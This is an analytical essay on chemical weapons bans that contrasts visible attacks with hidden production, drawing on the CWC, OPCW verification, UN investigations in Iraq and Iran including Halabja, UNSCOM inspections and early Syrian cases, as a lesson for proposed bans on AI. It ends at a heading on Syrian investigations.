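# Visible use and hidden production of chemical weapons, and what the difference means for bans on AI

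## The stages of a chemical weapon's life and the rules for each

Chemical weapons kill or injure through a chemical's toxic effect on the body rather than through blast or fire. The term covers the chemicals themselves and the shells, bombs and other devices that carry them. Their modern history began in April 1915, when German troops released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium, and both sides used gas for the rest of the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, also bans making and keeping them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that members comply.

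A gas attack on a town is hard to hide, while a laboratory or a bunker can stay secret for years. Proposals to restrict artificial intelligence are similarly divided between those that would ban particular uses of an AI system and those that would ban building it. The world has a century of experience with both kinds of rule for chemical weapons.

### How the agents injure, and what they leave behind

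Sulphur mustard is an oily liquid that gives off a harmful vapour. It binds to DNA and proteins in the skin, eyes and airways. Victims often feel little at first. Blisters, eye injuries and lung damage appear hours later, and a heavy dose also destroys bone marrow. Fragments of mustard stay attached to blood proteins, where a laboratory can find them for weeks, sometimes months. Traces in urine fade sooner. Mustard evaporates slowly and dissolves poorly, so it can last in soil for weeks, or for years where the ground is cold or sheltered. Intact shells from the First World War still contain active mustard.

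Chlorine is a gas, heavier than air, that reacts with moisture in the eyes and lungs to form corrosive acids. The lungs fill with fluid and the victim suffocates. Its use is much harder to prove. The cloud disperses within minutes or hours, chloride is everywhere in soil and in the body, and the few telltale compounds that chlorine forms in human tissue fade quickly and can also come from ordinary inflammation. Wood and some other materials hold unusual chlorinated compounds for longer, but investigators still rely heavily on the cylinders, the corrosion and bleached plants around them, witnesses, medical records and video.

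Nerve agents, such as sarin, VX and the Novichok group, block an enzyme that switches off nerve signals to muscles and glands, which then become overstimulated. Pupils shrink to pinpoints, the victim drools and convulses, and breathing can stop within minutes. Sarin evaporates quickly, whereas VX is oily and can stay on a surface for days or weeks. Blood samples can reveal the agent's bond with the enzyme for several weeks, and urine carries breakdown products for a shorter time. In soil, sarin decays into compounds that have almost no other source, and chemists may be able to find them years later. Impurities can also survive in the ground or inside a munition, and may indicate how someone made the batch.

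So the easiest of these agents to obtain, chlorine, is also the hardest to prove.

### What an outsider can see at each stage

Research needs only a few chemists, a laboratory and very small amounts of material. Outsiders may notice odd purchases, or scientists who stop publishing, but they mostly depend on defectors and spies to detect it. Finding a nerve agent in a laboratory does not prove that a state is developing weapons, because the CWC allows work on protection, and a defence institute may lawfully hold small amounts to test masks and antidotes.

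Production is larger and leaves more signs, such as bulk orders of ingredients, waste and unusual security. But most of these signs have innocent explanations. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were all used as weapons in the First World War, and all are used to make ordinary commercial products. Pesticide factories and weapons plants both handle toxic chemicals in corrosion-resistant equipment behind fences. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who contributed a chapter to Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that Iraq's weapons programme of the 1980s used several plants of types common in civilian industry.

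Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that inspectors can count missiles, which are few and fairly easy to spot. They can rarely do the same with chemicals, so they rely on something closer to risk assessment and spot checks. Trapp, who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW, makes an exception for weapons and specialised production equipment, which inspectors can account for systematically once the owner has declared them.

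Stockpiling makes the purpose much less ambiguous, because artillery shells filled with sarin have no industrial use. But a bunker of chemical shells still looks much like a bunker of ordinary ones in satellite images, so an inspector has to go inside and take a sample.

Using a chemical weapon is harder to hide than making one, because use puts the chemical into people and places that the attacker does not fully control. Patients reach hospitals, relatives talk, and fragments of the weapon lie in the street. Even so, a poison meant for one person may pass for a natural illness, and an army that holds the ground after an attack can keep investigators out until the traces have faded.

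### The Geneva Protocol: a ban on use alone

The 1925 protocol addressed only this last, most visible stage, and only in wars between states. It had no inspectors and required no declarations. Many governments ratified it with reservations that kept a right to answer a chemical attack in kind, or to use the weapons against states outside the protocol (Masterson 2021, *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*). In Trapp's view, these reservations largely reduced the protocol to a promise not to use chemical weapons first.

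Such a promise gives a government a reason to own the weapons, since it cannot retaliate with gas it does not have. Production and possession remained legal, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building stockpiles during the Cold War, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* recounts. The protocol did not always prevent open use either. Italy ratified it without reservation in 1928 and used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s. The main powers, however, largely refrained from using gas in the Second World War.

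This history makes it harder to compare visible and hidden breaches. Until 1997 a secret arsenal usually broke no global treaty, so for most of the century the hidden stages were under no ban whose success anyone could measure.

### The CWC: a ban on every stage

The CWC closed that gap. Members may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must destroy any they own, and either destroy their production facilities or convert them to peaceful use. The treaty text reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre also bars them from using riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. Only four states are not members: Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed but not ratified the treaty.

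The central definition does not depend on a list of forbidden substances. Article II, as the OPCW publishes it, treats every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are:

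- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare; and
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control, an exemption whose limits states dispute.

A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore lawful, but it becomes a chemical weapon once someone intends to drop it on a village. The rule also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, which Trapp describes as one of its key roles. Its practical weakness is that inspectors can check the types and quantities of chemicals but not what someone intends to do with them. The purpose is usually clear once a chemical has been used in an attack, but not while it sits in a storage tank.

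Inspectors could not check every chemical, so the treaty adds three lists, called schedules, to focus their work. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could be used in a weapons programme but also have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers those that industry does make in bulk, such as phosgene. A further category includes many other plants that produce organic chemicals above certain amounts. Kelle (2023), in *The CWC at 25*, stresses that the schedules are a tool for verification and do not define what a chemical weapon is. Chlorine is on none of them, and states need not declare their stocks of it, but using it as a weapon is as illegal as using sarin.

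### Declarations and routine inspections

Verification starts with a state's own declaration. A new member has 30 days to send it to the OPCW, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty. The declaration must list any chemical weapons and production sites, and the state must also report on relevant industry every year. A missing declaration is weak evidence that a state is cheating, though. At the end of 1999 almost a third of first declarations were still missing, which Trapp attributes largely to slow preparation, ignorance of the duty and weak administration.

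Inspectors then compare the declaration with the site. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports 3,518 inspections connected with chemical weapons up to August 2025, and 4,891 inspections of industry in more than 80 countries. Kelle reports that industry inspections grew from 28 in 1997 to 200 in 2007 and settled at 241 a year from 2014. More than half of those inspections were of general organic-chemical plants outside the schedules, which makes sense given what Iraq had done with ordinary factories.

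This large system works well for checking whether a declared site matches its description, but its routine inspections don't cover secret sites. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility also leaves out plants that can make less than one tonne a year. Making a weapon in a smaller plant is still illegal, but an assassin needs far less than a tonne.

### The tools for suspected cheating

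The negotiators created the challenge inspection for secret sites, and on paper it solves the problem of hidden production. Any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member state, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of elected member states, can stop the inspection.

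As of October 2025, no government had ever requested a challenge inspection. Mathews recalls that in 1992 some people expected three or four requests a year. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the Director-General reported that since 1997 no member had requested either a challenge inspection or the treaty's other special tool, a formal investigation of alleged use. The organisation still trains for both, although 51 states had yet to name the airport or border crossing where a team could enter.

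States left their strongest tool unused in the Syrian case. Trapp suggests that they feared the political risk, and that a botched inspection could also have damaged the mechanism itself. Masterson argues that the lack of any precedent for using it may have led Syria's government to conclude that it could keep and use some chemical weapons with little danger of a penalty.

Governments have preferred milder steps, such as formal requests for clarification and improvised missions. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom filed a request in March 2026, and Russia answered eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). OPCW teams on improvised missions have worked on cases of use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom, without the formal procedure for alleged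 use.

These missions show that the organisation can adapt, but they have a weaker basis than the treaty's own procedures. Trapp warns that members have not agreed a standard of proof for them and that their terms depend on bargaining with the states most concerned. Voluntary contributions have usually paid for them, so they can lose funding when a donor withdraws. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

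An investigation also requires a request, because the OPCW's permanent staff cannot open one on their own initiative. The Director-General reminded the Executive Council of this in the OPCW (2025) statement to its October session. An attack creates much more pressure to make a request than a suspicious warehouse does, because an attack leaves victims and pictures of them.

### Detection, attribution and consequence

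Visibility can help a ban in three separate ways. It can help establish that a prohibited act took place (*detection*), identify who carried it out (*attribution*), and bring about the penalty, sanction or loss that follows attribution (*consequence*).

Some chemical attacks in Syria passed the first test, because the world knew of them, but failed the second, because investigators named no official culprit. From 2015 to 2017, the UN and the OPCW ran a Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which examined incidents where OPCW fact-finders had already concluded that someone had used, or had probably used, a toxic chemical. By Masterson's tally, the JIM held the Syrian government responsible for four incidents and the Islamic State group for two. It examined others without naming anyone.

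Hidden production is often harder to detect than an attack but easier to attribute. Whoever finds a nerve-agent plant on a military base rarely needs to ask whose it is. After an attack, the chemical evidence may be clear while who carried it out remains in dispute, particularly in a war where several forces operate nearby.

The consequences of a violation depend more on politics than on chemistry. The OPCW's members can suspend a violator's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The OPCW is not a court and cannot send a case to the International Criminal Court. Even identifying the perpetrators often falls to governments. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, for example, welcomed the OPCW's technical help with a Ukrainian-led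 search for perpetrators.

Visible breaches should make a ban easier to enforce, since nobody can punish a breach that nobody has found. But detection is only the first of three steps, and a ban may also fail at attribution or consequence. A government that expects to escape either may not mind being detected. The evidence is also lopsided, because researchers can study only the hidden programmes that eventually came to light, and nobody knows how many never did.

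## Iraq: open attacks on Iran, then a hidden arsenal that inspectors had to account for

Iraq and Iran were at war from September 1980 to August 1988, and from 1983 Iraqi forces attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and later with nerve agents. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol around 1930, so the attacks were illegal, but no treaty yet banned making or stockpiling chemical weapons. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical weapons under international supervision. During the war with Iran, UN specialists had needed six days in Iran to establish that someone was using chemical weapons, whereas UN inspectors spent most of the 1990s trying to account for Iraq's arsenal and never finished.

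### The first UN mission, March 1984

On 3 November 1983, Iran first complained to the UN of chemical attacks. Iraq opposed a separate investigation and wanted the UN to deal with the war as a whole. Over the winter, hospitals in several countries treated Iranian patients, and the press reported that doctors there had not ruled out chemical weapons as the cause. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, then sent four specialists on his own authority: Gustav Andersson, a Swedish research chemist; Manuel Dominguez, a Spanish army doctor; Peter Dunn, an Australian defence scientist; and Ulrich Imobersteg, who ran the Swiss defence ministry's division for nuclear, biological and chemical protection. Their findings appeared as the UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984).

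On 14 March the specialists visited two places in the war zone. At Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh, a stretch of open desert where Iran said Iraqi aircraft had attacked the day before, they found an unexploded bomb leaking liquid. Volunteers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards drew samples from it while the specialists watched. The specialists packed the samples themselves, ran a first test in a Tehran hospital and sent them by hand to two defence laboratories, at Umeå in Sweden and Spiez in Switzerland. Both laboratories identified mustard, though the Swedish chemists put its purity above 98 per cent and the Swiss at just under 90. Nine other damaged bombs at the two sites were of the same type, and the specialists judged that they were not designed as ordinary explosives.

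The medical evidence was consistent with the other findings, as Dominguez concluded that 32 of the people he examined in this first round showed the effects of mustard. One soldier's white blood cell count had fallen to 300 per cubic millimetre, against a normal level of about 6,000, and he died the same night. The team also saw twelve bodies, including six returned from hospitals in Stockholm and Vienna.

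The evidence for tabun, a nerve agent, was weaker at first. On 18 March, the day before the team left, Iranian officials urgently asked it to examine new evidence. At an infirmary in Ahvaz, the specialists received a liquid that, according to one Guard, a comrade had collected from a leaking bomb after an attack the previous day. They asked to see parts of the bomb, but the officials said there was no time to fetch them. Both laboratories found tabun in the liquid, but nobody on the UN team had seen where it came from.

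The patients made the story much more credible. More than 40 men from the reported attack were still in the infirmary. The six Dominguez had time to examine had streaming eyes and slight tremors, and most still had pinpoint pupils, although they had already injected themselves with atropine, an antidote. Laboratory reports for two of them showed far below normal levels of the enzyme that nerve agents block. The symptoms and tests showed exposure to a nerve agent, and the sample from the Guards showed that it was tabun. To stage this, Iran would have had to possess tabun and poison its own soldiers with it.

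The specialists concluded unanimously that aerial bombs had spread mustard and tabun in the areas they inspected, but they could not say how widely. They did not say who had dropped the bombs, because Pérez de Cuéllar had asked them only whether anyone had used chemical weapons and, if so, what type and to what extent. They recorded the description of three Iraqi aircraft as the Guards' account.

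The Security Council took up the report on 30 March. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *2524th Meeting* (1984), the session lasted ten minutes. The president read a statement that named no attacker but strongly condemned the use of chemical weapons and called on "the States concerned" to respect the Geneva Protocol.

### Two years from detection to attribution

One short mission could prove only a small part of what Iran alleged. In *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq–Iran War* (1984), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) treated only one attack, at Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh, as conclusively verified. Iran had reported at least 14 more within about a month, which it said had wounded over 2,200 more people. SIPRI thought the UN evidence substantially supported at least six of those other claims.

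In April 1985 Dominguez went alone to examine Iranian patients in Ghent, Recklinghausen and London. *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* recounts that he again found mustard, possibly combined with hydrogen cyanide, and that most patients said aircraft had dropped it. The Council responded that it was appalled by the use of chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers, now identifying the victims but still not naming the attacker. Iran quoted this and other UN statements in a later protest to the Secretary-General, *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (UN Security Council, 2002). The letter also quotes Iraq's reply to the 1985 statement, that it would use "all means available to it" if Iran attacked again.

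Iran launched an offensive into southern Iraq on 9 February 1986 and soon reported new gas attacks. It also hinted that it might retaliate in kind if the UN could not stop them. Iraq denied the charge and accused Iran of using chemical weapons, but did not take up an offer to have the UN team investigate on Iraqi soil. The same four specialists investigated, though a family emergency kept Imobersteg from travelling to Iran. Their instructions now covered the circumstances of any chemical weapons use, which their 1984 brief had not included.

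The report of this mission, the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général pour enquêter* (1986), shows how long evidence of a mustard attack can last. Near Abadan, the team's portable detector picked up traces of mustard vapour in two-week-old bomb craters, despite unusually heavy rain and some decontamination. At a field hospital that Iran said aircraft had bombed the day before, the reading at one crater went off the scale. The laboratories in Umeå and Spiez confirmed mustard in the soil, and Umeå also found it in a patient's hair. The specialists saw more than 700 victims in Tehran and Ahvaz.

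The chemical and physical evidence did not identify who was responsible. Spiez found the new mustard very similar to the 1984 sample, and the metal fragments resembled the earlier bombs, but those bombs had carried no national marking. The new evidence of responsibility came from Iraqis. The team interviewed nine wounded Iraqi soldiers in a Tehran hospital, and nearly all of them said that bombs from Iraqi aircraft had injured them, either after their capture or surrender or in the no man's land between the two armies. They had identified the planes as Iraqi because the planes were bombing Iranian positions and Iranian guns were firing at them. A captured Iraqi pilot said he had flown two "special missions" with chemical bombs, which needed special authorisation. He described bombs like those the team had examined in 1984.

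These men were prisoners of the state making the accusation. The specialists recorded that the men spoke freely, though through an interpreter and with two doctors in the room. The pilot described the bombs accurately, but the UN had published their colour, weight and markings two years before, which weakens his account as evidence. The soldiers' evidence is stronger because they had mustard injuries, gave consistent accounts, and had been in or near positions that Iraq had good reason to bomb. The specialists concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces on many occasions.

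On 21 March 1986 the UN Security Council finally named Iraqi forces and condemned their use of chemical weapons as a clear breach of the Geneva Protocol. But its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1986) also put pressure on Iran by condemning the prolongation of the war and observing that Iraq was willing to stop fighting. The note was a statement by the Council's president and set no penalty.

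The attacks continued, and in 1987 the specialists found that chemical weapons had now injured civilians in Iran, including a pregnant woman and her two small daughters. One of the girls, aged four, died less than two hours after the team saw her. The Council again named Iraqi forces. The specialists told the Secretary-General that there was little more they could do technically, and that only concerted political action could save the Geneva Protocol from irreparable damage.

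### Halabja and the attempts to blame Iran

On 16 March 1988, aircraft dropped chemical weapons on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq near the Iranian border. Iranian troops had just taken the town. Iran flew in foreign journalists, and Patrick Tyler of the *Washington Post* reported more than 100 bodies of women, children and elderly men lying in the streets and courtyards. He put the dead at hundreds and perhaps thousands. Iran said that around 5,000 people had died and more than 7,000 had been injured. Later estimates of the dead mostly run from about 3,200 to 5,000. Nobody could make a careful count, because the town had changed hands in battle and many survivors had fled.

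The UN sent a smaller team to investigate Halabja, the deadliest chemical attack of the war, than it had sent in 1984. Dominguez travelled to Iran on 28 March with one UN official and no chemist or munitions expert. He examined or observed 66 patients in hospitals and villages but did not reach Halabja. According to the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général pour enquêter* (1988), 62 of the patients had mustard injuries and four had symptoms of a nerve agent. Two of those four said they had been exposed in the attack on Halabja on 16 March.

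Iraq then accused Iran of gassing Iraqi soldiers near the town on 30 and 31 March, so Dominguez went on to Baghdad. He found mustard injuries in all 39 soldiers whom he examined closely. Iraqi officers told him that shells and aircraft had delivered the gas, but Iraq did not let him visit the site, citing security. The injuries did not show that Iran was responsible, since Iraqi prisoners had described being hit by their own air force two years earlier. Dominguez's report established that both sides had mustard injuries but not who had caused them. Pérez de Cuéllar also declined to say which country was responsible, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that April.

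By then a second version of the attack was circulating in Washington, in which both armies had gassed Halabja and Iran had caused most of the deaths. The Trench (2018), a website on chemical and biological disarmament, traces this version to 23 March 1988, when a US State Department spokesman and a Defense Intelligence Agency message both implicated Iran. The agency attributed most of the casualties to cyanogen chloride, which it said Iraq had never used and Iran had shown interest in. It thought Iraq had probably caused the mustard injuries.

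The argument assumed that a cyanide agent was present and that only Iran would have used one, and both assumptions were weak. Cyanogen chloride disperses so fast that armies have found little use for it, and Halabja's climate would have made a lethal concentration even harder to achieve. Dominguez found no decisive evidence that anyone had used cyanide, although an Iranian doctor thought some patients from the town had cyanide poisoning, and they improved when treated for it. The 1986 mission had already noted another possible source of cyanide, since tabun can release hydrogen cyanide when a bomb explodes. Iraq had tabun, and The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* points out that making it had also given Iraq a supply of cyanide.

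In its 2002 letter, Iran also argued that its army had no reason to poison a town that it held and whose people opposed Baghdad. Iran had an interest in making this argument, but it is a reasonable one. Survivors also blamed an Iraqi aircraft, and two captured Iraqi officers, whom Iran presented to the press, said they had watched Iraqi planes drop the bombs. In 2010 an Iraqi court sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid, the commander of the campaign against the Kurds, to death for the attack.

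Iraq made another accusation that summer, which could be tested better because Iraq showed UN specialists grenades that it said came from Iranian forces. According to Iran's letter, which quotes the mission's report, some of the grenades were rusty and leaking and had no marks of origin. A detector reacted to their crates, but laboratory analysis of the liquid from one grenade could not confirm any chemical warfare agent. The mission did not endorse the claim that Iran had attacked.

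### Why the response was weak

The United States, the Soviet Union, France and the Gulf monarchies all had reasons to fear an Iranian victory, and several of them were arming or financing Iraq. From July 1987 the Security Council also had a ceasefire plan, resolution 598, which Iraq had accepted and Iran had not. Iran claimed in its letter that some members wanted to prepare an arms embargo against it and therefore avoided an investigation that would put Iraq in the wrong. Iran had an interest in making this claim, but the Council's wording gives it some support. The Council had named Iraqi forces as users of chemical weapons in 1986 and 1987. In May 1988, two months after the pictures from Halabja appeared, the attacks had become worse, but the Council adopted resolution 612, which did not say who had used the weapons and told both sides to refrain from using them in future.

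In July, a two-member mission found that Iraq was still making large-scale chemical attacks on Iranian forces. On 26 August, six days after a ceasefire took effect, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 620. Its preamble records the missions' finding that attacks on Iranians had become "more intense and frequent" (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 620 (1988)*, 1988). The Council promised to consider measures if anyone used chemical weapons again, but imposed none for the attacks of the previous five years.

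Iraq was gassing Kurdish villages in the north at about the same time. Staff of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee investigated, and the committee published *Chemical Weapons Use in Kurdistan* in October 1988. The Senate voted for sanctions against Iraq that autumn, but they never became law.

Iraq faced no serious penalty for its chemical attacks while the war lasted, although the UN Security Council had attributed them to Iraq. Courts punished a few individuals much later, after Saddam Hussein's government had fallen. They included al-Majid and Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader whom a court in The Hague convicted in 2005 of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq the raw material for mustard gas.

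### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

Pérez de Cuéllar had sent the first team without settled rules, citing humanitarian principles and the moral responsibilities of his office, but in November 1987 the UN General Assembly turned the practice into a lasting procedure. As described in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, any member state can report an alleged attack. The Secretary-General may then send a team and must report the results to all member states. The Security Council endorsed the procedure in resolution 620, as published by the ICRC, and encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate promptly. The General Assembly approved detailed guidelines in 1990. Under these, a team should record where and when it took samples, estimate how far the evidence supports the allegation, and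 include the opinions of any of its members who disagree.

The Mechanism's main advantage is that no permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2026) stresses that the Mechanism is under the Secretary-General's sole authority. It has no permanent investigators. Instead, states nominate specialists and laboratories in advance, and the roster had 660 qualified experts in December 2025, according to the UNODA newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). A team also still needs access to the site it wants to examine, as Dominguez had found near Halabja.

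Teams working under the new guidelines investigated claims from Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and from Syria in 2013, according to UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations of the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*. The OPCW now handles chemical cases in countries that belong to the CWC, so the Mechanism covers chemical cases in other countries and cases involving biological weapons.

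It also had the same limit as the 1984 mission. Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had spent years as a UN inspector in Iraq, led the 2013 mission in Syria. He writes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that its task was to examine whether attacks had taken place, "not to find a perpetrator".

### The programme behind the attacks

While the UN was proving that Iranians had mustard injuries, outsiders knew much less about where the mustard came from. In May 1984 SIPRI still could not say whether Iraq made its agents or bought them abroad. One clue was the Spanish instructions on the fuses of the bombs that the UN team examined. US officials were also telling reporters that a West German firm had supplied equipment to a plant near Samarra, north of Baghdad.

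That plant was the Muthanna State Establishment, the centre of Iraq's chemical weapons programme, which operated under the cover of a pesticide business. Foreign companies, many of them West German, supplied buildings and equipment, and traders in several countries supplied ingredients. Much of this trade was legal at the time because the same goods had ordinary industrial uses. The attacks drew more attention to the trade than any inspection did. The United States restricted exports of certain chemicals to Iran and Iraq in March 1984, within days of the first UN report. In 1985 a number of exporting countries began to coordinate their controls in what became the Australia Group, but Muthanna continued to produce chemical weapons.

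Inspectors got access to Iraq's arsenal only after the country had lost a war. In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to surrender its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and the facilities that made them. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this. UNSCOM's inspectors, backed by economic sanctions, could make surprise visits and had other powers that the OPCW has never exercised in any country.

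In its first declaration, which was three pages long, Iraq disclosed what Sellström calls its first-generation chemical weapons and concealed the rest of its programmes. Even the disclosed stockpile was large. Between 1992 and 1994 the inspectors used Muthanna itself as a destruction site, and UNSCOM eventually supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions and some 690 tonnes of agent.

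The inspectors could not destroy some weapons that bombing in 1991 had left too badly damaged to move, so these stayed in two bunkers at Muthanna. Iraq declared a chemical stockpile when it joined the CWC, as Masterson notes. The bunkers were still a problem in June 2014, when armed groups overran the complex and disabled its surveillance cameras, according to an Iraqi letter to the UN described in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*.

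### VX and the defection of Hussein Kamel

Most of the weapons that Iraq surrendered were types whose use the UN had already documented. But no UN mission had identified VX on the battlefield, and Iraq at first admitted only to researching it. Inspectors investigated imports of ingredients and inconsistencies in Iraq's statements, and by early 1995 Iraq had admitted trying to produce it.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, the Iraqi government led inspectors to a chicken farm stacked with crates of weapons documents and claimed that Kamel had hidden them there. After four years of denials, it admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also now declared that it had made about 3.9 tonnes of VX between 1988 and 1990, but maintained that the VX was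 unstable and that it had never put any into weapons.

The physical evidence on this last point was inconclusive. In 1998 a US army laboratory reported breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed. Iraq rejected the result, and tests of other fragments in France and Switzerland did not settle the matter. All three laboratories were testing metal dug up years after Iraq had blown up the warheads, whereas after the 1984 attack two laboratories had agreed within days on the identity of a liquid from a bomb that the specialists had seen on the battlefield.

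Kamel's defection was a triumph for the inspectors, but it also showed how much they had missed. In the weeks after he defected, Iraq disclosed what four years of intrusive inspections, backed by sanctions and occasional air strikes, had failed to uncover. Kamel also told the inspectors, in an interview in Amman, that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons in 1991. US and British officials later cited this claim much less often than the concealment his defection had exposed.

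### The weapons that were no longer there

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed large numbers of undeclared weapons without keeping adequate records. It told the inspectors about this in 1992. The secret destruction violated Resolution 687, which required Iraq to destroy its weapons under international supervision. It also removed the best evidence Iraq could have offered in its own defence. Inspectors dug up fragments and interviewed the people involved, but they could not determine exactly what Iraq had destroyed.

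Inspectors tried to work out what Iraq still had by taking what it had made or imported and subtracting what it had used in the war and what it had destroyed. Every figure came from Iraq or from incomplete records, however, and the figures for wartime use conflicted. Iraq had declared that it used up about 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but according to an Iraqi air force document, it dropped about 13,000. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that the difference of 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, was unaccounted for. A month later he warned the Council against concluding that the missing weapons existed. Poor wartime bookkeeping could have produced the same difference.

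Sellström explains that even a handful of missiles filled with VX or anthrax would have threatened Iraq's neighbours, so the inspectors had to rule out stocks and workshops small enough to fit almost anywhere. Iraq's declaration had grown from three pages to more than ten thousand, but UNSCOM still could not guarantee that the country was free of banned weapons. It is hard to see what would have satisfied it, since a single hidden shell could prove that Iraq was cheating and inspectors could not rule one out however many empty warehouses they found.

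Iraq's record made suspicion reasonable. It had lied about VX and biological weapons, and it had obstructed inspectors until they left in December 1998. It may also have had a reason to leave some doubt, since Saddam Hussein told American interrogators after the war that Iran must not see how weak Iraq was. But Sellström also blames the inspectors' sources, which were mostly the intelligence agencies of Western governments that wanted Saddam Hussein gone. In his view, these agencies lost their objectivity and constantly gave UNSCOM stories about Iraqi cheating. The stories made Iraq and other countries distrust the inspections, which made the stories harder to check.

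Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC. They carried out hundreds of inspections in under four months and found some empty chemical warheads and undeclared documents, but no active programme. In March 2003 a US-led coalition invaded, with Iraq's supposed weapons as its main public justification.

The coalition's search team, the Iraq Survey Group, could search anywhere and question prisoners. In October 2003 its head, David Kay, reported that it had found no stocks of such weapons. Its final report a year later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. A US presidential commission judged in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong". Over the following years American troops found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, many corroded and all made before 1991. These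 were remnants of the arsenal Iraq had used against Iran, and they show that even an occupying army can miss thousands of shells.

The errors of the early 1990s and of 2003 had a common cause. Inspectors who cannot see a weapon have to reason from purchases, missing records and evasive officials, and these look much the same whether a state is hiding an arsenal or hiding how it got rid of one. An inspector who trusted Iraq in 1992 would have missed its VX and biological weapons, while one who distrusted it in 2003, after years of Iraqi lies, was wrong about its stockpile. Attacks can also lead to false accusations, as the one on Halabja did, but that dispute was over who had gassed the town, and no one could seriously claim that nothing had happened. With a hidden arsenal, it is unclear whether the weapons exist at all, and the time to settle that is while they are being destroyed, with inspectors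 present to count them.

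## Syria: how investigators established attacks and named those responsible

UN specialists confirmed chemical attacks on Iran two years before they named Iraq as the attacker. In the Syrian civil war, governments created special bodies to name attackers, and some cases took far longer. The war grew out of protests against President Bashar al-Assad in March 2011 and lasted until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. By January 2026, investigators had attributed ten chemical attacks in Syria to government forces and three to the Islamic State group, which had seized parts of Syria and Iraq.

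### Ghouta, August 2013

Åke Sellström's UN team arrived in Damascus on 18 August 2013 to investigate earlier allegations. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs close to the capital. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the US government's count. The inspectors reached the area on 26 August, during a brief ceasefire. They collected soil, examined rocket remains and took blood from 34 survivors, most of whom tested positive for sarin. In September they reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered the sarin.

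Syria was not yet a member of the CWC, so the team worked under the Secretary-General's Mechanism and had no authority to name a culprit. But it published the directions from which two of the rockets seemed to have come. Outside analysts traced these directions on a map and found that they crossed at a Syrian army base more than nine kilometres away. Others then calculated that one of the rocket types could fly only about two kilometres, which left the launch site in dispute. In early 2014 a separate UN commission on human rights in Syria judged that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile.

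Neither of the two bodies that later attributed attacks in Syria has determined who was responsible for Ghouta, the deadliest chemical attack of the war. Their mandates covered only incidents that OPCW fact-finders had examined first, and the fact-finders started work in 2014, after Ghouta.

### The Fact-Finding Mission and the Joint Investigative Mechanism

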